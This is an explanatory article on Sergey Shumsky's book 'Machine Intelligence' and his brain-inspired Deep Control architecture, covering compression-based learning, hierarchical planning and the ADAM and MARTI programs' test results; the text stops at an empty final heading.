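# Sergey Shumsky's «Машинный интеллект» (Machine Intelligence): its theory of learning, the brain and general AI

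## What is the book, and how does it explain learning?

*Машинный интеллект. Очерки по теории машинного обучения и искусственного интеллекта* (*Machine Intelligence. Essays on the Theory of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) is a Russian-language book by the physicist and AI researcher Sergey Shumsky. According to its published description, it examines the nature of mind, both human and artificial, from the perspective of machine learning theory. Shumsky wants to achieve artificial general intelligence, and he proposes building the brains of future robots from the basic mechanisms of the human brain. He also discusses how increasingly powerful AI will fit into people's lives and what the next 10–15 years may bring. The intended readers include people who might want to join the work in what the description calls "a new science of mind".

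Shumsky's background is in the mathematics of fitting models to data. He holds the Russian degree of candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, roughly a PhD. At the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow, he worked on learning theory with A. S. Nuzhny, and they wrote *The Bayes regularization in the problem of function of many variables approximation* (Nuzhny and Shumsky, 2003). While still there, he wrote a long lecture on reverse-engineering the brain, published in *Лекции по нейроинформатике* (Lectures on Neuroinformatics, 2015). By the time of *ADAM — модель искусственной психики* (ADAM, a Model of an Artificial Psyche; Shumsky, 2022), he had moved to the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, where the Laboratory of Cognitive Architectures works on minds for robots. He has also written a later popular book on the social and economic effects of machine intelligence, *Vospitanie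 mashin* (roughly, "The Upbringing of Machines"). The 2015 lecture came before *Machine Intelligence* and the 2022 paper came after it, and both give his account of learning in technical detail.

### Why a general AI would have to learn

Machine learning means building programs whose behaviour comes from data or experience, rather than from rules a programmer writes by hand, as in ordinary software. *Методы построения байесовских сетей* (Methods for Constructing Bayesian Networks; Terentyev and Bidyuk, 2005) describes it as the reverse of mathematical modelling. A modeller works out the consequences of known laws, while machine learning is an attempt to recover causes from their consequences, the data.

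Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which consist of simple computing units joined by adjustable weights. Each layer builds its features from those of the layer below, so a network trained on photographs may progress from edges to shapes to faces without anyone defining an edge for it. In his lecture, Shumsky dates the basic principles to 2006–2007, when several laboratories found, almost simultaneously, how to train such networks with millions of weights. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, occasionally receives a reward, and has to find out which actions bring the most reward over time, without being given the right answers.

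Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to match people across all fields. Shumsky also uses the older phrase "strong AI" (сильный ИИ), and in the 2022 paper he contrasts it with weak AI, his term for the systems of the day, each of which imitated a narrow range of human abilities. He notes that researchers in the 1950s regarded chess, theorem proving and translation as intellectual tasks, and later came to include image recognition and the purposeful behaviour of animals. He wants AGI to be a single "artificial psyche" that joins the sensory, motor and strategic kinds of intelligence.

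In the lecture, Shumsky explains why such a system should learn instead of having its makers put in what they know. He compares the brain with the computer design that John von Neumann sketched in the 1940s, in which an active processor works on a passive memory. Programmers supply the algorithms in that memory, so any intelligence the machine has must come from outside. An animal has no programmer, so its brain has to produce its algorithms as well as run them. It does this by trying out models of the world and ways of behaving and keeping those that work. By 2022, Shumsky's group had made this kind of learning a design requirement. The builders of earlier cognitive architectures (designs for a whole artificial mind) had mostly written in the knowledge and skills by hand, but the group wanted the machine to develop both by interacting with its surroundings.

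### Learning as compression

In the theory behind Shumsky's account, learning means finding a shorter description of experience, which amounts to predicting better. If a stream of events has any regularity, a record of it can be shorter than the stream itself, because the record can leave out whatever the regularity determines.

Information theory supplies the link. A symbol that a predictor expected with probability p costs −log₂ p bits to record. Probability one half costs one bit, one quarter two bits, one eighth three. A symbol that was certain costs nothing, and a symbol to which the predictor gave probability zero has no code at all. Over a whole sequence the costs add up:

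L = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits needed to record one outcome, using a prediction made from everything that came before, so a predictor that gives higher probabilities to what happens yields a shorter record. Practical coding methods produce records within a couple of bits of the total.

But the sum has a loophole. One could bring it down to zero by choosing, after the fact, a "predictor" that was certain of exactly the sequence that occurred. The theory closes the loophole by charging for the model as well. The best model M of the data D is the one that minimises

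L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data once one has the model.

Here is an illustration, which is not Shumsky's. Take 100 binary symbols, which cost 100 bits raw. Suppose that a rule which takes 10 bits to state guesses each symbol in turn, gives its guess a probability of 0.95, and is right 95 times. Each hit costs 0.074 bits and each miss 4.32. The hits come to about 7 bits and the five misses to about 21.6, so with the rule itself the whole description takes about 39 bits. Some rival descriptions of the same symbols do worse:

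| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The rule, with 5 misses | 10 | about 29 | about 39 |
| The rule plus a list of its 5 exceptions | about 43 | 0 | about 43 |
| A "model" that is a copy of the data | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last two fit the data perfectly but give longer descriptions than the plain rule. In the third row, stating how many exceptions there are and where they fall takes about 33 bits, more than the plain rule needs for its mistakes. If another hundred symbols arrive and the regularity holds, the plain rule needs only about 29 more bits, because the rule itself has already been described. The copy gives no way to predict the new symbols. The patched rule treats everything outside its list as certain, so it has no code for the next exception. Terentyev and Bidyuk describe this problem when they warn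 that explaining the available data well does not guarantee good forecasts, because needlessly complex models adapt to more than the typical regularities.

These ideas predate Shumsky. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed making predictions by considering every program that could have produced the data, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of the program's length. No computer can carry this out in full. Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length, from 1978, is practical because it compares only the models within a chosen family. Both approaches have the weakness that a model's length depends on the language in which it is written. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a long record but can matter a lot for a short one. The rule above, for example, would have saved nothing if it had taken 75 bits to state.

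Shumsky's early research dealt with another form of the same trade-off. Nuzhny and Shumsky treated fitting a function of many variables as an inverse problem, which means reconstructing causes from effects. Most such problems are ill-posed, meaning that very different answers can fit the data and a small change in the data can greatly change the answer. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the fitting error to narrow the range of admissible solutions. If the penalty is too weak, the function fits random variation in the data, while too strong a penalty makes it miss the pattern. Nuzhny and Shumsky proposed a systematic Bayesian method for choosing the penalty.

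Bayes's rule ranks models by the product P(M) × P(D | M), the probability of the model before seeing the data times the probability it gives to the data. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the two-part sum above, in which a less probable model takes more bits. The first entry in Nuzhny and Shumsky's list of references is David MacKay's "Bayesian Interpolation", a 1992 paper that explains the penalty on complexity in these terms. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets and so can give little to any one of them; the "Occam factor" measures this loss. The Bayesian information criterion, a rougher measure of the same penalty, adds about ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter fitted to n observations. For 100 observations that is 3.3 bits per parameter, so the ten-bit rule in the illustration adds about as much as three parameters.

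### From bits to the brain

In the lecture Shumsky carries compression over to the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and there he argues in terms of networks and does not count bits. He begins with autoencoding. A network must reproduce its input at its output after passing it through a hidden layer, and training pushes that layer towards an economical code from which one can restore the input. A single layer can get much the same result without checking its output against the input, he adds, if its units compete with one another and each connection changes by a simple rule:

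ΔWᵢⱼ ∝ xᵢyⱼ − ⟨xᵢyⱼ⟩

Here xᵢ is the activity of an input unit, yⱼ is the activity of a coding unit, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. If the two units are active together exactly as much as usual, the connection does not change, so learning happens only on unexpected events. Unexpected events also account for most of the bit count in the illustration, where the five misses take up three quarters of the bits needed for the data. This similarity does not prove that the rule finds the shortest code.

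The network can predict once it receives its own previous code along with the next input. The code then compresses the history of inputs, so one can roughly recover from it the present input and then the earlier ones in turn. In a visual system, such a code implicitly holds the speeds of objects as well as their positions, which helps the system pick out the objects and predict where they will be next. Shumsky adopts a theory, new at the time, that the neocortex works this way with a delay of about 100 milliseconds. Its proponents had shown on a fairly realistic model of the visual cortex that the scheme sharply improves the recognition of objects in complex moving scenes. This result is good evidence that the scheme works as engineering, but weaker evidence that living brains use it. Shumsky says only that the scheme was "perhaps" responsible for the neocortex's growth during evolution.

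In Shumsky's account, the neocortex keeps stable combinations of features that have predictive power and discards whatever is accidental. Because it compresses experience in this way, it is poorly suited to remembering a single event, even one that matters a great deal to the animal. Shumsky assigns that role to the hippocampus, an older part of the cortex that can store arbitrary patterns and sequences. Within its limited capacity, the hippocampus records events that are significant to the animal and replays them many times, for instance during sleep, so that the neocortex gradually learns them.

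Both halves of the idea reappear in the 2022 paper, in the brain-inspired design that Shumsky calls Deep Control. The system joins the pairs of symbols that most often occur together into longer units, a standard data compression technique, and describes its situation in those units. With each plan of action, it also forecasts what its sensors will register. It can then learn by comparing the forecast with the actual readings, even without a reward, which Shumsky sees as an advantage over ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

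### What compression leaves out

A short description of the world does not determine what an agent should want or do. Two animals may have the same excellent model of a river, but if one is thirsty and the other has just drunk, they should behave differently. An agent that cared only about short descriptions would do well to face a blank wall, because the view can be encoded in very few bits.

Shumsky had accepted a version of this objection by 2015. The cortex works by association, with one pattern calling up others, and he likens the result to waves spreading over water. Since the cortex has no mechanism of concentration, it cannot think on its own. He assigns the choice to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that let through the one among the competing activities with the highest expected value and hold back the rest. They learn these values with the help of dopamine, a chemical messenger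 whose release Shumsky takes to be proportional to

δₜ = rₜ − ⟨rₜ⟩,

the reward received minus the reward that past experience led the animal to expect. If it expected 4 units and gets 4, it learns nothing. If it gets 6 it comes to value the choice more, and if it gets 3, less. The rule has the same shape as the one for the cortex, a departure from the average, but it tracks what is worth having where the cortex tracks what goes with what.

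There is a complication in what counts as value. The usual theory of reinforcement learning takes the value of an action to be the sum of the rewards that will follow. In the lecture Shumsky takes it to be the sum of the δ's, the pleasant and unpleasant surprises, which he calls joy, and he points to the rats that will stimulate the release of dopamine in their own brains to the point of exhaustion, with no benefit to themselves. An agent of this sort would lose interest in any reward it had come to expect in full. For the machine of 2022 he went back to something more conventional. A value function, separate from the model of the world, holds the system's preferences, and in the simplest case it learns by a standard algorithm called SARSA:

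V(w) ← V(w) + α(r + γV(w′) − V(w))

Here w is a chain of observations and actions that the system treats as one unit, w′ is the next chain, r is the reward, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets how much the future counts. Since V(w′) already includes an estimate of what comes after w′, value spreads back from a reward to the steps that led to it. The system can then learn to prefer a first step that brings no reward itself but leads to one later.

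This answers the objection about choice, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about wanting, because neither kind of learning produces the reward itself. Shumsky says that in the brain the reward comes from still older structures, the hypothalamus and the amygdala. The hypothalamus handles the body's needs and inborn reflexes, and the amygdala learns to attach inborn evaluations to outside signals. In the machine, one of the sensor readings serves as the reward, r. Shumsky writes that such a system has free will in the sense that it carries out only plans it makes itself. People would steer it, he writes, by adjusting its rewards, for example by raising the reward for a task they want done.

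## How does Shumsky turn the brain into a design for a machine?

Deep networks learn their own hierarchy of features, but Shumsky argues that they do not yet do the same for plans. In his 2015 lecture he treated deep learning as a model of only the sensory half of the cortex. The cortex has another hierarchy, which organises purposeful behaviour from the top down, and applied machine learning had not taken it up. He called the next step "Deep Control". As an early sign of it he cited Google's £400 million purchase of DeepMind, a small English company whose program had learned to play computer games from the picture on the screen. In his 2022 article he argues that no deep learning system has yet gone from a broad intention down to the details through a hierarchy it learned for itself, and he uses another DeepMind program as an example of what is missing.

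### The trouble with long plans

Shumsky starts from the "standard model of the mind", which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017 to summarise what designers of cognitive architectures broadly agree on. The model's central component is a working memory, which corresponds to the current activity of the cortex. A long-term store holds rules of behaviour, and the mind repeatedly selects one rule and carries it out. Each "cognitive act" takes a few tenths of a second, and all behaviour consists of chains of these acts.

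Shumsky accepts this picture but says it doesn't explain how a mind puts together sensible chains that last for minutes, days or years. In these architectures, a rule can contain several stages, so plans can have levels, but programmers write the levels by hand. He quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who wrote in 2019 that every existing method of hierarchical planning relied on a hierarchy supplied by people, and that nobody yet understood how a machine could learn one.

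The levels matter because they reduce the size of the search. With c options at each step, there are c^L possible sequences of L steps. Shumsky's example is AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go. He credits its success to the "intuition" of its network, which evaluates positions and proposes good moves. But the network proposes moves only one step ahead, so before each move the program searches a tree of variations dozens of moves deep. Shumsky calls this brute force, which is a little unfair because the network steers the search towards promising moves and the program never visits most of the tree. Still, every line it examines is a string of single moves. Shumsky argues that people instead begin with a rough idea of how to reach the goal, choose among a few options at each level, and work out in detail only the stage they are about to carry out.

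As an invented example, suppose a planner has ten options at each of nine steps, which gives 10⁹ possible sequences. If it groups the steps into three blocks of three, with ten options for each block, it has 10³ = 1,000 outlines to compare. Once it has chosen one, it fills in only the current block, which takes another 1,000 comparisons, so it can start acting after about 2,000. Filling in the other two blocks when their turn comes brings the total to 4,000.

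The planner searches only ten options for each block, but three steps with ten options each make 1,000 possible blocks. It must therefore start with ten good ones and be able to estimate fairly well how each turns out without going through its steps. If the best sequence uses some other block, the planner will miss it. So the hierarchy shifts much of the difficulty from searching to learning the blocks, which is the part Russell said nobody understood.

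Shumsky's claim that deep learning had no hierarchical planning is too strong if it covers every kind of learned hierarchy. *ADAM: A Prototype of Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic AGI*, a 2023 paper by Shumsky and O. V. Baskov, cites several earlier attempts, including the "feudal networks" of 2017, in which a manager network learns to set goals for a worker network. Feudal networks had two levels, though, and Shumsky and Baskov want a stack of levels with a "potentially unlimited planning horizon".

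### What he takes from the brain

Neuroscientists still don't understand much of how groups of neurons work, and Shumsky expected in the lecture that the fine details could take them decades to work out. He therefore proposed copying the brain only at a high level, by reproducing its main subsystems, what each learns, and how they connect. He follows a scheme by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, in which the cortex learns without a teacher, the basal ganglia learn from reward, and the cerebellum learns from worked examples.

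The neocortex suits this approach because it is surprisingly uniform. Shumsky describes it as a sheet 2–3 mm thick, made up of columns of about 10,000 neurons, each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs. Neighbouring columns inhibit one another, so in any small patch, which he calls a hypercolumn, only one of several dozen columns stays active. A hypercolumn is like a dial with several dozen settings, which might represent one of 32 compass directions or one letter of the alphabet. The human neocortex has roughly 100,000 hypercolumns, and their settings together describe the situation.

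This gives him something close to symbols, which is why Deep Control uses the whole column as its building block instead of the single neuron, as *MARTI-4* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2022) describes. Igor Pivovarov and Shumsky have written a series of programs that implement the design. The size of the block varies from paper to paper. *MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025) puts the number of columns in the neocortex at about 200 million. That figure fits "mini-columns" of about 100 neurons, which Shumsky warned readers in 2015 not to confuse with columns.

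Shumsky also estimates how finely the basal ganglia can choose among the activities that the cortex proposes. Their output stage has about 300,000 neurons. If 100 neurons act together as one switch, there are 3,000 switches, or one for every 30 or so hypercolumns. The basal ganglia can then select only which patch of cortex acts, and the columns inside the patch settle the details by local competition. The estimate is rough because the figure of 100 is an assumption and because he divides the hypercolumns of the whole neocortex among switches that mainly serve the frontal lobe. But an error of a few times would not change his conclusion that the basal ganglia make a coarse choice and the cortex settles the details.

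The same pattern repeats across the brain in a hierarchy of levels, each with its own portion of cortex, basal ganglia and dopamine system. The limbic system, which registers the body's needs, sets a goal. The prefrontal cortex turns it into a plan with intermediate goals, the premotor cortex expands each of these into a chain of actions, and the sensorimotor cortex carries them out. Shumsky (2022), in *Brain-inspired new AGI architectures*, traces how evolution gradually built this hierarchy. If a mouse and a human share one basic design and differ mostly in the number of modules, an engineer who gets one module to work can make the machine more capable by adding others.

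Shumsky thinks humans differ from mice in more than the number of modules. In the lecture he says humans have a highly developed network of frontal and parietal areas, which can partly disconnect the brain from the outside world and try out courses of action in imagination. The 2022 machine has no separate part for this, and all its layers plan in the same way. It also has no counterpart to the cerebellum. In his account, the cerebellum copies the solutions found by the cortex and basal ganglia and runs them quickly, without feedback, which frees the slower system for new problems.

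Shumsky holds that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next given its own commands, and he makes this a defining principle of the machine's design.

### Inside one layer

Deep Control is a stack of layers of the same type, each working on a longer time scale than the one below it. At every moment the bottom layer receives a list of numbers,

xₜ = (r, o, a)ₜ,

where r is the reward, o the sensor readings and a the state of the actuators, such as a robot's motors. It has to return the next list. For the sensors, which it does not control, the entries are forecasts; for the actuators they are actual commands.

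The list first goes to the Coder, which turns it into symbols. The Coder has several modules, and each sorts past lists into clusters of similar ones in its own way. A new list gets one label from each module, the label of the cluster it falls into. Shumsky gives the example of seven modules with 30 clusters each. The Coder has to store only 210 clusters, but the labels can combine in 30⁷ ways, about 22 billion. He wants more than 10 billion, his upper estimate for the number of cognitive acts in a human life. (Four acts a second for eighty years comes to about that.)

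Next the Parser looks for chains that recur in the stream of symbols. It joins the pair that occurs most often into one unit, then does the same again with the units it now has. Shumsky borrows the word "morpheme" from linguistics for these units. Suppose that one module of a robot's Coder produces A when the arm reaches out, B when the hand closes, C when the object rises and D when it slips away, and that the record so far is

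A B C A B D A B C A B C

The pair AB occurs four times, more than any other, so the Parser joins it:

AB C AB D AB C AB C

Now the most frequent pair is AB followed by C, which occurs three times. Joining that gives

ABC AB D ABC ABC

Twelve symbols have become five morphemes, if D counts as a morpheme of one symbol. Philip Gage published this way of compressing data in 1994, and Shumsky and Baskov cite him. In MARTI-5, the Parser joins pairs as it goes along. It counts how often one symbol follows another and makes the pair a new unit when the count passes a threshold, unless the unit would be too long.

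The morphemes are the blocks that hierarchical planning needs. The robot stores only the three-step chains it has often gone through, so nobody has to program them by hand. But frequency is a crude test, because a clumsy robot will store its fumbles as readily as its successes, and it may never store a rare manoeuvre that would have saved it from a fall.

Semantic memory records how often one morpheme follows another. In the robot's record, ABC has led once to AB and once to another ABC. Shumsky calls this memory semantic because he thinks an action's meaning depends only on what comes before and after it, much as a word's contexts fix its meaning. He divides the memory into independent "heads", one for each module of the Coder. For single symbols, each head needs a table of 30 × 30 = 900 entries, so seven heads need 6,300. A single table for all the combined codes would have 22 billion rows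 and as many columns.

The value function, V, learns what each morpheme is worth by the SARSA rule, which moves V(w) a fraction α of the way from its old value to r + γV(w′). Say the robot gets a reward of 1 for each lift, and currently gives ABC a value of 4 and AB, the grasp that ends in a slip, a value of 2. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. The robot completes ABC, gets its reward and goes on to another ABC. The new value of ABC is

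4 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 4) = 4.06.

If AB had come next instead, the same lift with the same reward would have ended at 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 2 − 4) = 3.88, because it led to something worse.

In this form the rule discounts the future once per morpheme, however long the morpheme lasts. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten morphemes away counts for about a third of its full value. That is ten moments ahead if each morpheme is a single symbol, and thirty if morphemes average three symbols. Longer morphemes therefore lengthen the planning horizon even within one layer.

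The Planner combines the two kinds of knowledge. It takes the last morpheme that the Parser recognised, finds which morphemes may follow it, and picks the best one in the circumstances as its current plan. In the record, AB and ABC follow ABC equally often, so the Planner picks ABC for its higher value.

A morpheme contains observations as well as actions, so every plan is also a forecast, and it can include events the robot does not control, such as whether the cup slips. A planner that simply chose the most valuable chain would sometimes choose one that depends on good luck. Frequencies can correct for this if the Planner gives unlikely chains less weight, but Shumsky does not give a formula for that in the 2022 article. Pivovarov and Shumsky deal with part of the problem in MARTI-5. Their program tests whether knowing the last action makes the next value of an input feature much easier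 to predict, on average by at least one bit, which corresponds to a doubling of its probability. In the video game Pong, the player's own racket passes this test and the opponent's does not. The program then chooses its actions for their effect on the features that pass.

The Decoder carries out the plan step by step. In the bottom layer, it converts symbols back into numbers, which are motor commands and sensor forecasts. In a higher layer, which has no motors to command, it uses its memory of past episodes to give the layer below a ranked list of morphemes. The Planner in that lower layer picks the one that best suits the current situation. For example, if the higher plan is to put a cup on a shelf and the cup has just slipped, the lower Planner can choose a new grasp without changing the higher plan.

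### How the layers connect

When a Parser recognises a morpheme, it describes how the system uses that morpheme by passing up a list of how often other morphemes come before and after it. The Coder of the layer above sorts these lists into clusters, just as the bottom Coder sorts sensor readings. For example, the chains for picking up a cup with the left hand and with the right involve different motors, but the robot uses them in the same situations and does the same things afterwards, so the layer above gives them similar codes. That layer can then plan to pick up the cup without regard to which hand is used. Shumsky and Baskov describe the result as a hierarchy of formal languages, in which "higher-level alphabets contain the semantic meanings of lower-level vocabularies".

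The upper layer also runs more slowly, because it receives one input per morpheme. For the robot's record above, it would take five steps while the bottom layer took twelve. If each layer slowed things down tenfold, eight layers above the first would stretch a unit from 0.3 seconds to about a year. With a factor of three, it would take seventeen layers. This is encouraging, but it assumes that regular chains exist at every scale and that the machine lives through enough of them to count. A robot may grasp objects thousands of times a day, but it would need thousands of years to repeat a year-long project that often, so the higher layers would have to rely on likening new situations to old ones.

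### How much of the design is biology?

Shumsky matches four parts of the layer to parts of the brain, with differing degrees of confidence:

| Part of the layer | Counterpart in the brain | Shumsky's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | Hypercolumns of the neocortex | Vernon Mountcastle's experiments and Teuvo Kohonen's theoretical model |
| Parser | Recursive modules of the neocortex | Hypothetical |
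| Semantic memory | The neocortex's model of the world | He presumes that it is in the recursive modules |
| Value function | Basal ganglia | Research on learning from dopamine |

The recursive modules are patches of cortex that receive their own output as input, so they could encode sequences. In Shumsky's sketch, a central hypercolumn with long-range connections registers the current symbol, and the hypercolumns around it, which have only local connections, register the morphemes. He cites no experiment that has found this arrangement. A machine can use the Parser even if the cortex doesn't contain one, but the missing evidence matters for his account of the brain. The Parser learns the building blocks of plans, so the step meant to solve Russell's problem has the least biological support.

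Like the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whom he cites on this point, Shumsky emphasises prediction. In Friston's theory, living things act to minimise surprise, and an animal's preferences are represented as expectations about the states it will be in. Shumsky keeps preferences separate from expectations, in the value function. He also says he wants a working model of the psyche, whereas Friston and others offer theoretical ones.

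The idea that each column is a module that makes its own predictions comes from Jeff Hawkins, another theorist of the neocortex. Pivovarov and Shumsky credit him and his colleagues with the core biological mechanisms of MARTI-5, in which many simulated columns predict in parallel and vote on the next action. They say that Deep Control differs from earlier models of the neocortex by "uniquely" joining the cortex's predictive learning to reward learning in the basal ganglia. "Uniquely" is too strong if it applies to brain models in general, since Shumsky's own lecture cites a 2006 model by Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank of how the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia learn together.

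### What was in place by 2019

The name Deep Control and the division of labour between cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum date from the 2015 lecture. The 2022 article cites a 2018 lecture, "Deep Structural Learning: A New Look at Reinforcement Learning", for the learned hierarchy of plans. Pivovarov and Shumsky credit the architecture to "Shumsky, 2019", evidently *Machine Intelligence*, so the book already contained Deep Control as a design. The account of the layer here follows the 2022 article, and the book's version may have differed in its details. Shumsky and Baskov registered the ADAM program in 2021, two years after the book came out.

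## Have programs built on this design worked?

Programs built on Deep Control have learned two textbook control tasks and two old video games, with modest scores in the games. The point of the design is that a stack of layers should plan further ahead as it grows, but none of the tests in the ADAM and MARTI papers shows this. The first demonstration, Pivovarov's run on the control task MountainCar, is as old as the book and appears at the end of Shumsky's slides for a talk in February 2019.

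### ADAM

CartPole and MountainCar come from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. In CartPole, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. It gets 1 point for each time step the pole stays up, and the goal is to last at least 200 steps. In MountainCar, the program has to get a car from the bottom of a valley to a flag up the slope in under 200 steps, and it loses 1 point for each step. The engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed.

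Shumsky reports that ADAM's reward per episode rose in both tasks, and he plots 10,000 episodes of CartPole and 5,000 of MountainCar. He calls the results preliminary and gives no final averages or comparison with other methods. Both tasks are easy by the field's standards. A program by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson learned to balance a pole in 1983. ADAM used a single layer, so the tests suggest that the parts of a layer can work together, but they can't show whether several layers can. Shumsky writes in the abstract that ADAM learns more complex and longer-lasting skills as the number of levels increases, which was the aim of the design, but the article contains no test of this.

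In their 2023 paper, Shumsky and Baskov again report only that the single-layer version was tested on classic problems, but they explain why more layers ought to help. They cite a proof that the best version of Q-learning, a standard way to learn the value of actions, needs a number of iterations that grows as T³, where T is the planning horizon. Leaving constants aside, a horizon of 100 steps takes 1,000,000 iterations and a horizon of 10 takes 1,000. Two layers could cover 100 steps if each looked ten of its own steps ahead and each upper-layer step lasted ten lower-layer steps. The upper layer's 1,000 iterations would then take 10,000 time steps, a hundredth of the 1,000,000 that a single layer would need.

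The proof concerns the worst case. The saving depends on the lower layer learning good chains, and on those chains staying fairly stable while the upper layer learns to use them. Shumsky and Baskov point out that most work on hierarchical reinforcement learning has stopped at two levels, because layers that learn at the same time tend to become unstable. Only a multi-layer test could show whether Deep Control avoids this.

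They were running such a test on text, where the first layer should learn words, the next phrases and the one above sentences, and they promised the results in a separate article. They reported that ADAM, on one processor, reads about a gigabyte of text an hour however many layers it has, so it could get through the training text of the language model GPT-3 (1.2 terabytes, by their figure) in 50 days. Extra layers plausibly add little work, because if each layer passes up one unit for every five it receives, all the layers above the first add only a quarter to the work. But reading speed doesn't show how well ADAM learns. The natural measure of that would be how few bits it needs per character of new text, which isn't in the paper.

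### MARTI-4 and the reward for surprise

The MARTI programs play Atari games. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with rackets, and the first to reach 21 points wins. MARTI reads the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen image, because Pivovarov and Shumsky assume that the parts of the brain that control behaviour also receive preprocessed data.

Pivovarov and Shumsky gave each simulated column in MARTI-4 a random part of this memory, so one column might register only the ball's horizontal position and another only its height. Following the column with the highest predicted reward didn't work, because at every moment some column predicted a very high reward for a wrong move, since it lacked the rest of the information. In the version that worked, the simulated basal ganglia count how many columns predict a positive reward for each action and choose the action with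 the highest count.

In Pong a good move may not bring a point until hundreds of steps later, so MARTI-4 generates immediate rewards for pleasant surprises. Each column predicts the next symbol, and each symbol carries a forecast of reward. For example, when the ball seems about to pass the racket, a column may predict a situation with a forecast of −0.8. If the racket reaches the ball and the new situation has a forecast of +0.1, the column registers a surprise. When enough columns do so at once, or one column does so repeatedly, every column receives a reward of 1. This resembles the "joy" of Shumsky's 2015 lecture, except that unpleasant surprises don't count. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that the mechanism significantly improves learning, but they report no run without it.

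In test games cut off after 500 steps, MARTI-4 at first lost about 15–0. After 500–700 games, which took three to four hours on one processor, it was losing by one point on average. The short format makes MARTI-4 look stronger than it is, because longer rallies leave time for fewer points and so shrink the deficit even if the program seldom wins a rally. In full-length games it lost by 15.8 points on average, scoring about five to the opponent's 21. Random play lost by 20.9 points, and an older program that learned by SARSA lost by 19.

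Pivovarov and Shumsky call the results modest and attribute this to MARTI-4 having only two layers. But the upper layer combined the current symbols from three lower columns with the current action, so it received a new symbol at every step, just as the lower layer did, and did not work on a longer time scale. Each upper column had more information about the game, but the program still looked only two or three steps ahead.

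### How MARTI-5 finds itself

MARTI-5, published in December 2025, adds a way to work out which inputs the program controls. Pivovarov and Shumsky have it pick out the 10% of inputs that change most, about 13 of the 128 bytes. For each of these, it measures how much the last action helps to predict the next value:

PMI = log₂ [ P(wₙ | aₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) ]

Here w is the value of the byte, a is the action, and PMI is pointwise mutual information. After several thousand predictions, the program keeps a byte as part of "itself" if the average reaches 1 bit. In the trained program that the paper illustrates, one byte passed this test.

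As an invented example, take a racket that moves up, moves down or stays put equally often. Without knowing the action, each outcome has a probability of one third. If the racket always obeys, knowing the action raises this to 1, and the score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it obeys nine times in ten, the score falls to 1.02 bits and it barely passes. A racket with only two equally common moves would score 0.53 bits at the same reliability and fail, although the program plainly controls it. The threshold therefore suits a crisp video game better than it would a robot with a loose arm. (Later in the paper the top of the fraction becomes the probability of the action and the new value together. With random actions, that formula would give even a perfectly obedient racket 0 bits, so it is probably a slip.)

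MARTI-5 uses this knowledge to choose its moves. Fifty columns that receive the whole memory predict the most valuable next situation, which includes a position for the racket. Another fifty, which track only the racket and the last action, vote for the action most likely to bring the racket to that position. If no action gets three votes, the program moves at random.

Pivovarov and Shumsky say that separating self from world is necessary for self-awareness but not sufficient. They expect the objection that MARTI-5 has merely located something it can control, and reply that in an Atari game the self can't be anything else. That is fair for Atari, but the console's memory already contains the racket's position as a number. A camera image has no single pixel that represents the racket, so a robot would have to find its body before it could run the test.

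### How good are the scores?

In Breakout, the other game, the player bounces a ball off a racket to knock out bricks. The MARTI-5 paper gives these averages:

| Player | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.4 | −4 |
| SARSA | −19 | 5.2 |
| MARTI-4 | −15.8 | not given |
| MARTI-5 | −11.5 | 50 |
| Human | −3 | 31 |
| DQN | 20 | 168 |

Pivovarov and Shumsky write that MARTI-5 substantially outperforms the average human on both Breakout and Pong, but their table shows this only for Breakout. In its best game of Breakout, MARTI-5 scored 420, against 225 for the best game by DQN, the DeepMind program that Shumsky cited in his 2015 lecture. The DQN figures match those in DeepMind's first paper on DQN, from 2013. The version that DeepMind published in 2015 averaged about 400 in Breakout, and the human tester in that study beat the computer opponent in Pong by about nine points.

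It is also hard to tell how much self-detection contributed. MARTI-5 did better than MARTI-4 in Pong, but it had played 50,000 games to MARTI-4's 500, and the paper reports no run of MARTI-5 without self-detection. The extra practice may not fully explain the difference, since MARTI-4 had largely stopped improving by 500 games.

The 50,000 games came to about 170 million steps and took about 100 hours on one desktop processor, so MARTI-5 needed little hardware but a lot of play. DQN also learns while it plays and keeps refreshing its store of frames, although Pivovarov and Shumsky contrast MARTI-5's continuous learning with DQN's, which they describe as offline training on a fixed store of about ten million frames. Even if each of those ten million frames stands for four frames of the game, MARTI-5 had over four times as much play. Later networks need far less play. EfficientZero, a 2021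 program by Weirui Ye and colleagues, averaged about 20 in Pong and over 400 in Breakout after roughly two hours of play per game, although it needed graphics processors to learn that fast.

MARTI-5 also ran without hierarchical planning. Pivovarov and Shumsky left it out deliberately, to study the self-detection on its own.

### A test of two levels

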